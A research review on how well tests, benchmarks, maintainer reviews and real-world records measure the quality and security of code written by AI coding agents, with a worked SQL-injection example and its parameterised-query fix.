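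The reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 had far fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers still rejected most of the additional passing patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

These differences affect the ranking. METR estimated a time horizon for each model, meaning the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time:

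| Model | Patches that passed tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second by tests but ties for last by maintainers' decisions, and the rank correlation between the two orders is about 0.46. This evidence is only suggestive because it covers just five models, and METR warns that the horizons are imprecise because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The evidence that the gap between tests and maintainers is growing over time is even weaker, and nearly vanishes when the comparison includes only models that were the best at their release.

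The agents had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. An agent might take a minute to fix a style problem that a reviewer points out.

The models are also more than a year old. Hyrax (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of the first FrontierCode benchmark, whose criteria came from maintainers. METR's tasks are easier, so this score doesn't show how the model would do on them.

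Real merge records are much larger than this study but often lack the explanations it provides. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found no stated reason for 61% of the rejections. A pull request rejected without a stated reason may contain bad code, or the maintainer may not have wanted the change.

### When another developer extends the code

Reviewers can only predict whether code will be hard to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having developers change code that others had written with or without AI. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. Then 75 others, working without AI, each extended a randomly chosen solution. The study included only solutions that passed its acceptance tests, so it compared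 code that already worked.

One of its measures was CodeHealth, a score from the company CodeScene, where Borg works. A file with no code smells scores 10, and each smell lowers the score towards 1. None of the four main results differed significantly between the groups:

| Second developer's result | Extending AI-assisted code | Extending other code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
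| Mean CodeHealth | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median share of code that tests covered | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity, out of 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

This null result rules out only large effects. The 95% interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so a slowdown of more than a fifth remains possible. Borg and colleagues wanted 128 developers in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one.

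The times were also imprecise, because about half of the participants took breaks and many had to estimate how long they had worked. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution. If confusing code made some of the others give up, the results would not reflect that effect.

The CodeHealth scores are similar, but they combine differences that partly cancel out. Developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse more often (55% against 31%), but introduced the code smell "primitive obsession" less often (8% against 26%). Primitive obsession is the overuse of plain numbers and strings where a more meaningful type would be clearer.

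Adding a lot of code can also raise a project's CodeHealth score, because the score is an average weighted by file size. One participant in the first phase used AI to add 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines. Roughly 90% of the new lines were documentation, tests and an external library. The expanded application had the second-highest CodeHealth score in that phase, although the next developer would have far more text to search through.

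Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, when most participants who used AI worked with completion or chat tools, so their result may not apply to code that an agent writes with little supervision. It is hard to tell from project histories whether it does. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that AI-generated files receive fewer and smaller later changes than human-written ones, but this could mean either that the files work well or that developers avoid changing code they don't understand.

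### When an agent extends the code

Agents can repeat this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,377 benchmark tasks. For each task, the researchers removed the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent write them again. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the existing tests and had not already solved the original task. The agent then attempted that task twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human one.

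Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons (four models on four benchmarks), by as much as 13.1 percentage points. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human-written code 64% of the time.

Two standard measures, the cyclomatic complexity and the length of the agent's first version, did not predict which attempt would succeed. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its input or handles errors. For example, an agent's function might return a default value where the human version stopped with an error. With such changes, the odds that only the attempt on human code succeeded were 1.83 times as high (95% interval from 1.15 to 2.92). A language model traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

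Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and gave them to ten combinations of agent and model. The agents solved the second and third tasks 5.6 percentage points less often when building on their own earlier changes than when building on the developers'. In one case, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting text into lines, reused it in the next task and failed that task too.

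In 68% of these later tasks, the agent's earlier work was already failing tests. In the rest, its disadvantage on the new task was only 1.4 points, with an interval from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better. Pan and colleagues concluded that the main problem was inherited errors rather than code that was hard to build on, though the interval doesn't rule out a small effect from such code.

The two studies are easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest. In Patel and colleagues' study, the agents' code passed the existing tests but sometimes behaved differently in cases those tests did not cover, so some of what looks like poor maintainability may be incorrect behaviour that nobody had tested for. Pan and colleagues also found no link between the complexity or size of an agent's earlier change and failure on the next task.

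Neither study had people extend the agents' code. An agent can read a long function with unhelpful names in seconds, while a person may need an hour to work out what it does, so an agent's success at extending code may not show how hard that code would be for a person to maintain.

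## Security flaws that pass functional tests

Untested behaviour in a program is a security flaw if someone can use it to read, change or destroy data without permission. Functional tests rarely reveal such flaws because programmers test the inputs that ordinary users would supply, and attackers look for inputs the programmer never considered.

### The same lookup written two ways

The online shop's `customers_in` function was open to SQL injection as well as hard to read. Making it readable doesn't make it safe:

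```python
def customers_in(city):
    query = "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE status != 2 AND city = '" + city + "'"
    return [row[0] for row in get_db().execute(query)]
```

This version has clear names, opens the database through `get_db()` and no longer depends on the order of the columns. It returns Berg and Dahl for Oslo, so the developer's test passes. But it still joins the visitor's text to the query, so the same attack works. Entering `' OR '1'='1` as the city turns the condition into:

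```sql
status != 2 AND city = '' OR '1'='1'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'1'='1'` is always true, so the database returns every customer. The original function then filters out closed accounts in Python, but the tidier one leaks those too.

The repair is small:

```python
def customers_in(city):
    query = "SELECT name FROM customers WHERE status != 2 AND city = ?"
    return [row[0] for row in get_db().execute(query, (city,))]
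```

Programmers call this a parameterised query. The question mark is a placeholder for the city, which the database receives separately and treats only as a value to compare. No customer's city matches the attacker's text, so the function returns an empty list. Both versions pass the Oslo test, but only the second passes a test that enters the attacker's text and checks that the result is an empty list.

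Some flaws don't affect the output. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's version of a password check for the web framework Django. When an account has no usable password, Django's code runs a dummy check so that the response takes about as long as usual. The agent's version returned immediately. Its answers were correct, but an attacker could time them to find out which usernames exist.

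### Scoring function and security together

Joint benchmarks run functional and security tests on the same solution. They count a solution as secure only if it works, because a program that does nothing would otherwise count as secure.

BaxBench, released in 2025, tests models on writing the server side of 28 web applications in each of 14 frameworks, for a total of 392 tasks. After the functional tests, it attacks the finished applications with real exploits. The best model at its release, OpenAI's o1, produced working code for 62% of the tasks, and on average exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a more recent run of 28 tasks that produced 26 working applications, 17 of which (65%) had no successful exploit. The sample is small, and some security tests did not finish in five of the tasks.

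Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SusVibes, uses flaws that people introduced into real Python projects. For each task, the team found a change that had fixed a known vulnerability and restored the version before it. A language model removed the vulnerable feature and wrote a request describing only what the feature should do. The agent under test then had to build the feature. Existing tests checked its function, and tests from the original fix checked its security.

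The team kept a task only if the old, vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both. The functional tests had therefore missed a real flaw in all 186 tasks.

SWE-agent, a program that lets a model explore and edit a codebase, produced the most working solutions when it ran Claude Sonnet 4. It solved 57.0% of tasks, but its solutions were both working and secure in only 11.8% of tasks, so 79% of the working solutions were vulnerable. With Gemini 3 Pro, it solved far fewer tasks (37.1%) but produced secure, working solutions for slightly more (12.9%).

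Every task in the benchmark comes from a place where a person had already made a security mistake, so these figures are not an estimate of how often ordinary AI-written code is vulnerable. They also don't show that agents write less secure code than people do, because the original developers would have scored zero on security.

### Scores in 2026

Endor Labs, which sells security tools, has tested newer agents on a 200-task version of SusVibes. It tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that a vulnerability exists. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* with September figures from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026). Codex here is OpenAI's coding agent, not the 2021 model of that name, and Claude Code is Anthropic's agent.

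| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security has improved a lot, but more than half of the best agents' working solutions still contain the flaw. Functional scores are also a poor guide to which agent is safer. Cursor produced the same number of working solutions with Claude Opus 4.6 as with GPT-5.5, but more than twice as many secure ones with GPT-5.5.

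By the end of May 2026, Endor Labs had scored 21 combinations of agent and model. Across all 21, the functional and security rankings have a correlation of 0.63, partly because an agent that rarely produces working code must score badly on both. Among the 14 combinations that solved at least 60% of tasks, the correlation is about zero, with an approximate interval from −0.53 to 0.53. Excluding weak agents would lower almost any correlation, but buyers mostly choose among strong ones.

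The ranking at the top depends on whether memorized fixes count. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports security scores of 46.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.1 when solutions recalled from training are included. Endor Labs removes solutions that a language model judges to be recalled or copied, which lowers the scores to 32.4% and 37.4% and puts Fable 5.1 ahead.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 tasks in seven languages, with instructions that didn't mention security. The models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was also secure for only 25.1%. Some models reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models. They used one of those models to help write the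 tests and also included it in the evaluation, where it ranked in the middle.

In one task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a service that imports uploaded files. It wrote 33 of its own checks, fixed a bug they exposed, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it read the files with a default loader that lets the uploaded text specify which program objects to create. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader from the same library.

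Success also depended on the type of flaw. The six models' code was functional and secure in 34.3% of attempts where the risk was a memory error, such as writing past the end of an array, but in only 0.7% where the risk was revealing information the program should have withheld. Wu and colleagues explain that careful programmers check array bounds without being told to, whereas the instructions didn't specify which information was private. Some of these failures may therefore reflect missing requirements as much as careless code, although users who don't think about security will leave out those requirements too.

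### Reminders and copied flaws

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with four of the models after adding one sentence that asked for secure code. The share of solutions that were both functional and secure rose by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for three models and by 1.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Functional scores changed by about three points at most. Even so, only 46.2% of solutions from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were both functional and secure.

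Zhao and colleagues had less success with hints. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, its security score rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, but its functional score fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the model first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, it scored 14.5% on security and only 50.0% on function. The gain may have been smaller partly because their baseline already included a general security reminder and the model was older.

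*SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of secure code generation, found that models answer questions about secure-coding rules well but often break the same rules when they write code, so lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the failures. Insecure code already in a project can make the failures more common. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure.

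When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. Asking the agents for a separate review might therefore prevent many of these flaws.

### Whether developers catch the flaws

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, developers usually saw no difference in safety between the programs, so their choices could not reliably make up for weak tests.

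The best-known experiment on this question dates from the early days of AI assistants. For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, 85% of them students, up to two hours for a set of security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without AI. Everyone could search the web. Two researchers judged the solutions by hand:

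| Task | Secure with AI | Secure without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On the database task, 36% of participants with an AI assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without one. The assistant often built queries by joining strings, as the shop's function does, and participants copied its answers.

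The evidence is weaker than the paper's claim that the AI group's code was significantly less secure. The 7% represents one person. In a combined analysis of all five tasks, adjusted for experience and training, the effect of AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). None of the five separate analyses met the paper's stricter threshold, which corrected for multiple comparisons.

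Perry and colleagues found that, on every task, participants with an AI assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without one did. Participants who trusted the assistant most tended to have the least secure solutions. On the database task, participants without security experience copied 25.3% of the assistant's answers, while those with experience copied 6.7%. Copying an answer resembles accepting a completion in Copilot Arena, so insecure code could do well in a ranking based on such choices if most voters know little about security.

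Other studies only partly agree. In an early experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, 58 students wrote a linked list in C. The assistant helped them write correct code and increased severe security bugs by at most 10%. Asare and colleagues studied 25 students and professionals and found that GitHub Copilot improved security on harder problems but had no significant effect on simpler ones. The assistants were also changing. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions had dropped from 36.54% to 27.25%.

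*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which 44 professional developers worked on two Java tasks, one with Copilot (running GPT-4o) and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail account. On the Gmail task, which was harder, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without.

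Copilot had no significant effect on security, because no solution in either group was fully secure. For example, nobody checked that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to contact. The developers knew that the researchers would assess security, yet they disagreed that their solution was secure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on this overconfidence, whereas Perry and colleagues did.

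Only two developers deliberately asked Copilot about security. One received useful advice but submitted the code unchanged. When the researchers later added a request for a security review to the saved chats, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards but left most of the flaws in the Gmail task.

The evidence that AI makes developers' code less secure is mixed, but the evidence that developers overlook security flaws is much more consistent. Functional tests and quick preference votes can both miss these flaws, so security needs to be measured separately. Careful human review is possible but expensive. Haynes, whose employer sells an alternative to such reviews, estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's 156 working patches for half an hour each would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 to generate them.

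### What exploits and scanners miss

A successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one shows only that this particular attack did not work. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a system that writes exploits automatically. On BaxBench tasks, its exploits flagged security flaws in more than twice as many solutions as BaxBench's expert-written exploits did. In 11 of the 28 scenarios, they tested for the same flaw more thoroughly, for instance by trying more forms of attack. But unlike BaxBench's exploits, they did not look specifically for passwords stored as plain text.

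Security tests can also reject safe code. Tests written for an original fix may require details of that fix, as some SWE-bench tests do. Zhao and colleagues checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that were too specific. Endor Labs still found tests that almost no independent solution could pass, and it appears from its published scores to have left out 21 of the 200 tasks. Wu and colleagues inherited some tests with the opposite problem, which accepted a vulnerable program if it contained the right comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

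Static scanners look for dangerous patterns in code without running it. They are quick and can check code for which nobody has written an exploit. A scanner could flag the string-joining version of `customers_in`, but it might also flag a query that joins in a table name set by the programmer, which no visitor can change. Scanners also miss flaws that match none of their rules. Patir and colleagues warn that coverage varies by language and framework, and that code that passes a scan can still contain an exploitable flaw. Mousavi and colleagues tried a scanner known for its precision, but it missed the relevant mistakes in the encryption task, so they had two people review all the code instead.

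These differences make security percentages hard to compare. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) used the company's own scanner and found 55% of AI solutions secure, more than twice the best score in Wu and colleagues' main test. But Veracode's tasks were single functions, while Wu and colleagues chose difficult flaws from real projects and counted only code that also worked, so the gap does not show how many flaws the scanner missed.

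## Records of coding agents in everyday use

Benchmarks and controlled studies judge code that somebody requested for the purpose. Coding agents also leave records of ordinary work, including what users asked for, how they rated the result, which lines they kept and what they later had to repair. These records cover far more work than any experiment could. Nobody created them to measure quality, though, and each kind reflects a different decision:

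| Record | What it registers | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | How satisfied a user felt when the agent stopped | Waiting time, and which users bother to rate |
| Commit (a saved set of changes) | Which of the agent's lines the developer kept | How carefully the developer checked them |
| Merge | Whether someone with permission accepted the pull request | Who has permission, and the project's habits |
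| Follow-up fix | Whether someone noticed a fault and repaired it | How much people use the code, and how cheap a fix is |
| Long-term survival | How long the merged lines stay unchanged | Whether anyone has a reason to change them |

### Real requests and benchmark tasks

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 agent sessions from the code editors of JetBrains, their employer. A language model sorted the roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 types. Bug fixes made up 25.9% and new features 18.9%, whereas the two together make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Users also asked agents to explain code, plan changes, review work, reorganise code and run commands.

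The contrast comes partly from what is counted. A benchmark task is a whole job, while a message may be only one step in a job, so a feature request with four follow-up questions counts as one feature and four questions. About half of the sessions had a single message, and a third had at least three. The labels are also rough. On a sample of 100 sessions, labels from three language models matched each other 76.1% of the time on average, and there were no human labels to check them against.

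The mix of requests differs in other collections. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2%), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). *REAP* (2026) describes a benchmark drawn from one company's sessions, in which refactoring and feature requests are the most common types and no type exceeds a quarter. Real requests also tend to be shorter than those in standard benchmarks. *RealSWE* (2026) reports an average of 1,427 characters for SWE-chat, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 for four such benchmarks.

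The effect of these differences on scores is less clear. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages and tested four models on both versions. The split version cost about twice as much to run, but the share of tasks solved did not consistently rise or fall. Spreading a request over several messages is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between tests and users' opinions. However, the split tasks still contained every original requirement, and real users leave some out.

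*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on requirements that depend on the user. One simulated user is a shop owner who can't install software, and another is an analyst who isn't allowed to change the database. The agent has to pass the original tests and meet the user's requirements, which come up during the conversation. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, did both in 48 of 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues looked for tasks that a reference agent could solve in the ordinary version but not in the personalised one, so this score does not estimate how often agents fail real users.

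### Star ratings after the agent stops

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) applied PULSE, their method of combining real and predicted ratings, to the open-source coding agent OpenHands. Several of the researchers work for the company behind OpenHands. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions from 15,000 users. Each time the agent stopped, the interface asked for a rating from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of sessions (1,747), giving an average of 4.07 stars.

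To make use of the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent uploaded its code to the shared project. They then estimated the average rating for each version of the agent:

estimate = average real rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

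Suppose the rated sessions average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 4.0 for them and 3.8 for the unrated ones. The rated sessions were probably slightly better than average by chance, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops to 3.9. If the model always predicts half a star too high, the error cancels out because it appears in both predictions. The value of λ depends on how closely the predictions follow the real ratings. If the two are unrelated, λ is 0 and the estimate uses only the real ratings.

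The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues compared the two and found that people who rated had sent more messages, while the other differences were small. Annoyed users may still have left without rating for reasons the 15 features don't capture, and the model would not have learned from those users.

Chen and colleagues report that adding the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by almost 40% on average. This is surprisingly large, because the predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings. A correlation of r should shrink an interval to about √(1 − r²) of its width, so a correlation of 0.29 should narrow it by about 4%. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8. A model can appear that accurate when it predicts ratings it saw in training, but the resulting intervals would be too narrow.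 The real ratings alone are therefore a safer guide.

Even without the predictions, the ratings favour Claude Sonnet 4 over GPT-5. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to one of the two models, and the ratings for GPT-5 were 7.5% lower (interval 1.3% to 13.6% lower). Claude Sonnet 4's lead over its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was statistically significant only when the predictions were included.

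Chen and colleagues also matched seven types of task to benchmarks. A positive number in the table means that GPT-5 did better than Claude Sonnet 4:

| Type of task | Difference in user ratings | Difference on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test runs | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing issues in a codebase | +7.5% | +1.8% |
| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
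| Fixing vaguely described issues | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 led on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven types of task. Chen and colleagues call the two sets of results anti-correlated, reporting a correlation of −0.18 in their table and −0.11 in their text. But the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of numbers is +0.30, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.59 to 0.86. The data therefore show no tendency for users and benchmarks to disagree most where GPT-5's benchmark lead was largest.

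Most individual rows are also uncertain, and some had as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the prediction model's errors, ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars, so even with 35 ratings for each model, a difference would have a margin of error of about 14%. Users preferred Claude on four types of task, but the difference exceeds that margin only for writing code from scratch.

Data on two models can show that a benchmark lead does not always carry over to users' ratings, but not how often this happens. The seven comparisons are also not independent, because any general trait of GPT-5 would affect all of them. For example, GPT-5 ran at its high reasoning setting, and users may have disliked the wait, as some voters in Cognition's Arena Mode seem to have.

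Users sent fewer messages to GPT-5 than to Claude (an average of 13.5, compared with 19.2), and GPT-5 uploaded code in fewer of the rated sessions (45%, compared with 61%). Chen and colleagues infer that users gave up on GPT-5 sooner. But a language model that looked for complaints in users' messages found misunderstandings in fewer GPT-5 sessions (18%, compared with 28%). GPT-5 may have needed less correction, or users who gave up early may have had less time to complain. GPT-5's lower ratings make the second explanation more likely.

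### What developers keep and discard

SWE-chat links each session's log to the developer's commits, so it records what happened to the agent's code as well as what the user said about it. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers left out nearly 30%, and the agents rewrote most of the rest before the developer committed anything.

Whether developers keep an agent's code is an imperfect guide to its quality. Some discarded code may come from experiments that nobody meant to keep, and code that survives can still be flawed. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its output, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new problems per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Baumann and colleagues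 point out that developers may keep more code when the agent writes nearly all of it because they check less.

A single objection reveals little about an agent because users object so often. Claude Code users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. Even so, a language model gave 87.5% of all sessions at least 50 points out of 100 for success. Users seem to reach a good result partly by correcting the agent, while a benchmark like SWE-bench scores a single attempt. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

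The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who chose to share their work publicly, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Survival rates could be quite different at a company that reviews every line.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

None of these records separates the effect of a model from the effect of the people who choose it. Experienced developers may adopt new models first and give them the hardest work. A fairer comparison became possible in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. The suspension lasted from 12 June until 1 July. Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

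Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The study identified the model from a line that Claude Code can add to a pull request, naming the model that helped write it. The main outcome was whether the pull request was merged within seven days.

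The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the comparison group to estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose Fable 5 users merged 93% of their pull requests with the model and 90% without it, while the comparison group went from 92% to 91% over the same days. One point of the three-point drop affected everyone, so the loss of Fable 5 would account for the other two. Hua used a regression version of this calculation:

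Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₀P0 + β₁P1 + β₃P3 + error

Y is 1 if the pull request that developer i opened on day t was merged in time, and 0 if not. The term αᵢ accounts for each developer's usual merge rate, and γₜ for anything that affected everyone on that day. P0, P1 and P3 mark the Fable 5 users' pull requests from before the release, the first three days, and after access returned. The suspension period is the baseline, so the effect of having Fable 5 is the average of β₁ and β₃. The method assumes that, without the suspension, the two groups' merge rates would have changed in the same way.

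Access to Fable 5 was associated with a merge rate 1.4 percentage points higher (interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher). Hua also compared pull requests from the same 1,208 developers in the weeks before and after five other upgrades. Their merge rate was 0.9 points lower with the newer models (interval from 1.9 points lower to 0.2 higher). This comparison is not a natural experiment, because developers chose whether to upgrade, but its results are more precise.

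The merge rate had little room to rise, so the interval for Fable 5 includes large improvements even though it looks narrow. Even during the suspension, Fable 5's users merged about 92% of all their pull requests within a week. An increase of 1.4 points would eliminate about a sixth of the remaining 8%, and an increase of 4.3 points would eliminate more than half. Many users also didn't go back to Fable 5 when access returned, and its share of their Claude Code pull requests fell from 82% in the first three days to 27%. For pull requests that actually used Fable 5, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points, with an upper limit of 8.0, which would eliminate nearly all of the 8%.

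A merge also showed little more than that the author was satisfied. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. These merges are very different from the decisions in METR's review study, in which maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

Hua's results for automated checks are more informative, because about 19% of the pull requests that ran such checks failed at least one. After the five upgrades, the failure rate changed by only 0.3 points, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 2.0 higher, even though the new models had gained 5 to 18 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older models could already do.

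That explanation is plausible, but the paper's title is still too strong. A better model could finish the same work sooner, or with fewer corrections, without changing the merge rate. METR's pilot found a large speed gain with Fable 5 over the older Opus 4.6. Hua did count merged pull requests per week after six upgrades and found a 2.4% increase, but the interval runs from a 4.9% decrease to a 10.2% increase. The sample is also unusual, since only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests include the model's name in their description.

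### Who can merge

Whether a pull request is merged depends heavily on the project and the author's permissions, so raw merge rates are a poor way to rank agents. On seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 than for those naming Fable 5. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

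The same adjustment can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares pull requests for code that sets up servers and cloud services. Agents whose involvement was not disclosed had a merge rate 8.5 percentage points higher than human developers. But within the same project, and after adjusting for the size of the change, the tool and the month, their rate was 4.0 points lower than that of human developers. The undisclosed agents evidently worked more often in projects that merge nearly all pull requests.

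Permissions help explain why merge rates differ between agents and people within a project. In five projects covered by *Merged, Not Measured*, the merge rate was 41% for agents (almost all of them Devin) and 80% for people. Among pull requests that a third party had approved, the rates were 95% for agents and 96% for people. Reviewers approved agents' work less often, but people could also bypass review. Without third-party approval, 61% of people's pull requests were merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of agents'. In one project, a deletion stalled under a bot account but was merged after a person submitted it.

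A merge also does not mean that anyone examined the code closely. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports that 79.1% of 364 merged agent pull requests had no visible feedback or commits from a reviewer. Reviewers visibly gave feedback or added commits in 59% of Copilot's merged pull requests but in only one of Codex's 167. Two agents with the same merge rate may therefore have faced very different levels of scrutiny.

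Company records may give a better view of reviewed work. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary version of their paper, AI makes coding faster, quality does not appear to suffer, and business results have yet to catch up. Because these findings concern the use of AI in general, they don't show whether the models that score best on tests also produce the work that reviewers accept most readily.

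### Fixes after the merge

Faults that reviewers miss may show up later. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for such faults in 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents, and compared these with human pull requests from the same popular open-source projects. The agents' pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

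A later pull request counted as a possible fix if it was labelled as a fix, was merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether it repaired the earlier change. This step was needed because 20.9% of the agents' pull requests had a possible fix but only 3.68% had a verified one. One of the researchers checked 60 of the fixes the model had identified and found that 54 were correct.

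Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%). The numbers are much smaller than 6,774 because the human data ended earlier and each pull request needed 30 days of follow-up. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. Agents' work needed roughly one more fix than human work per hundred merged pull requests.

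The simplest explanation is that agents' code had more faults, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not adjust this comparison for the size or difficulty of the changes. Developers who work with agents may also open a separate pull request for a small repair that others would leave or fold into their next change, which would raise the count. The count could also be too low, because it excludes any fault that nobody noticed within a month.

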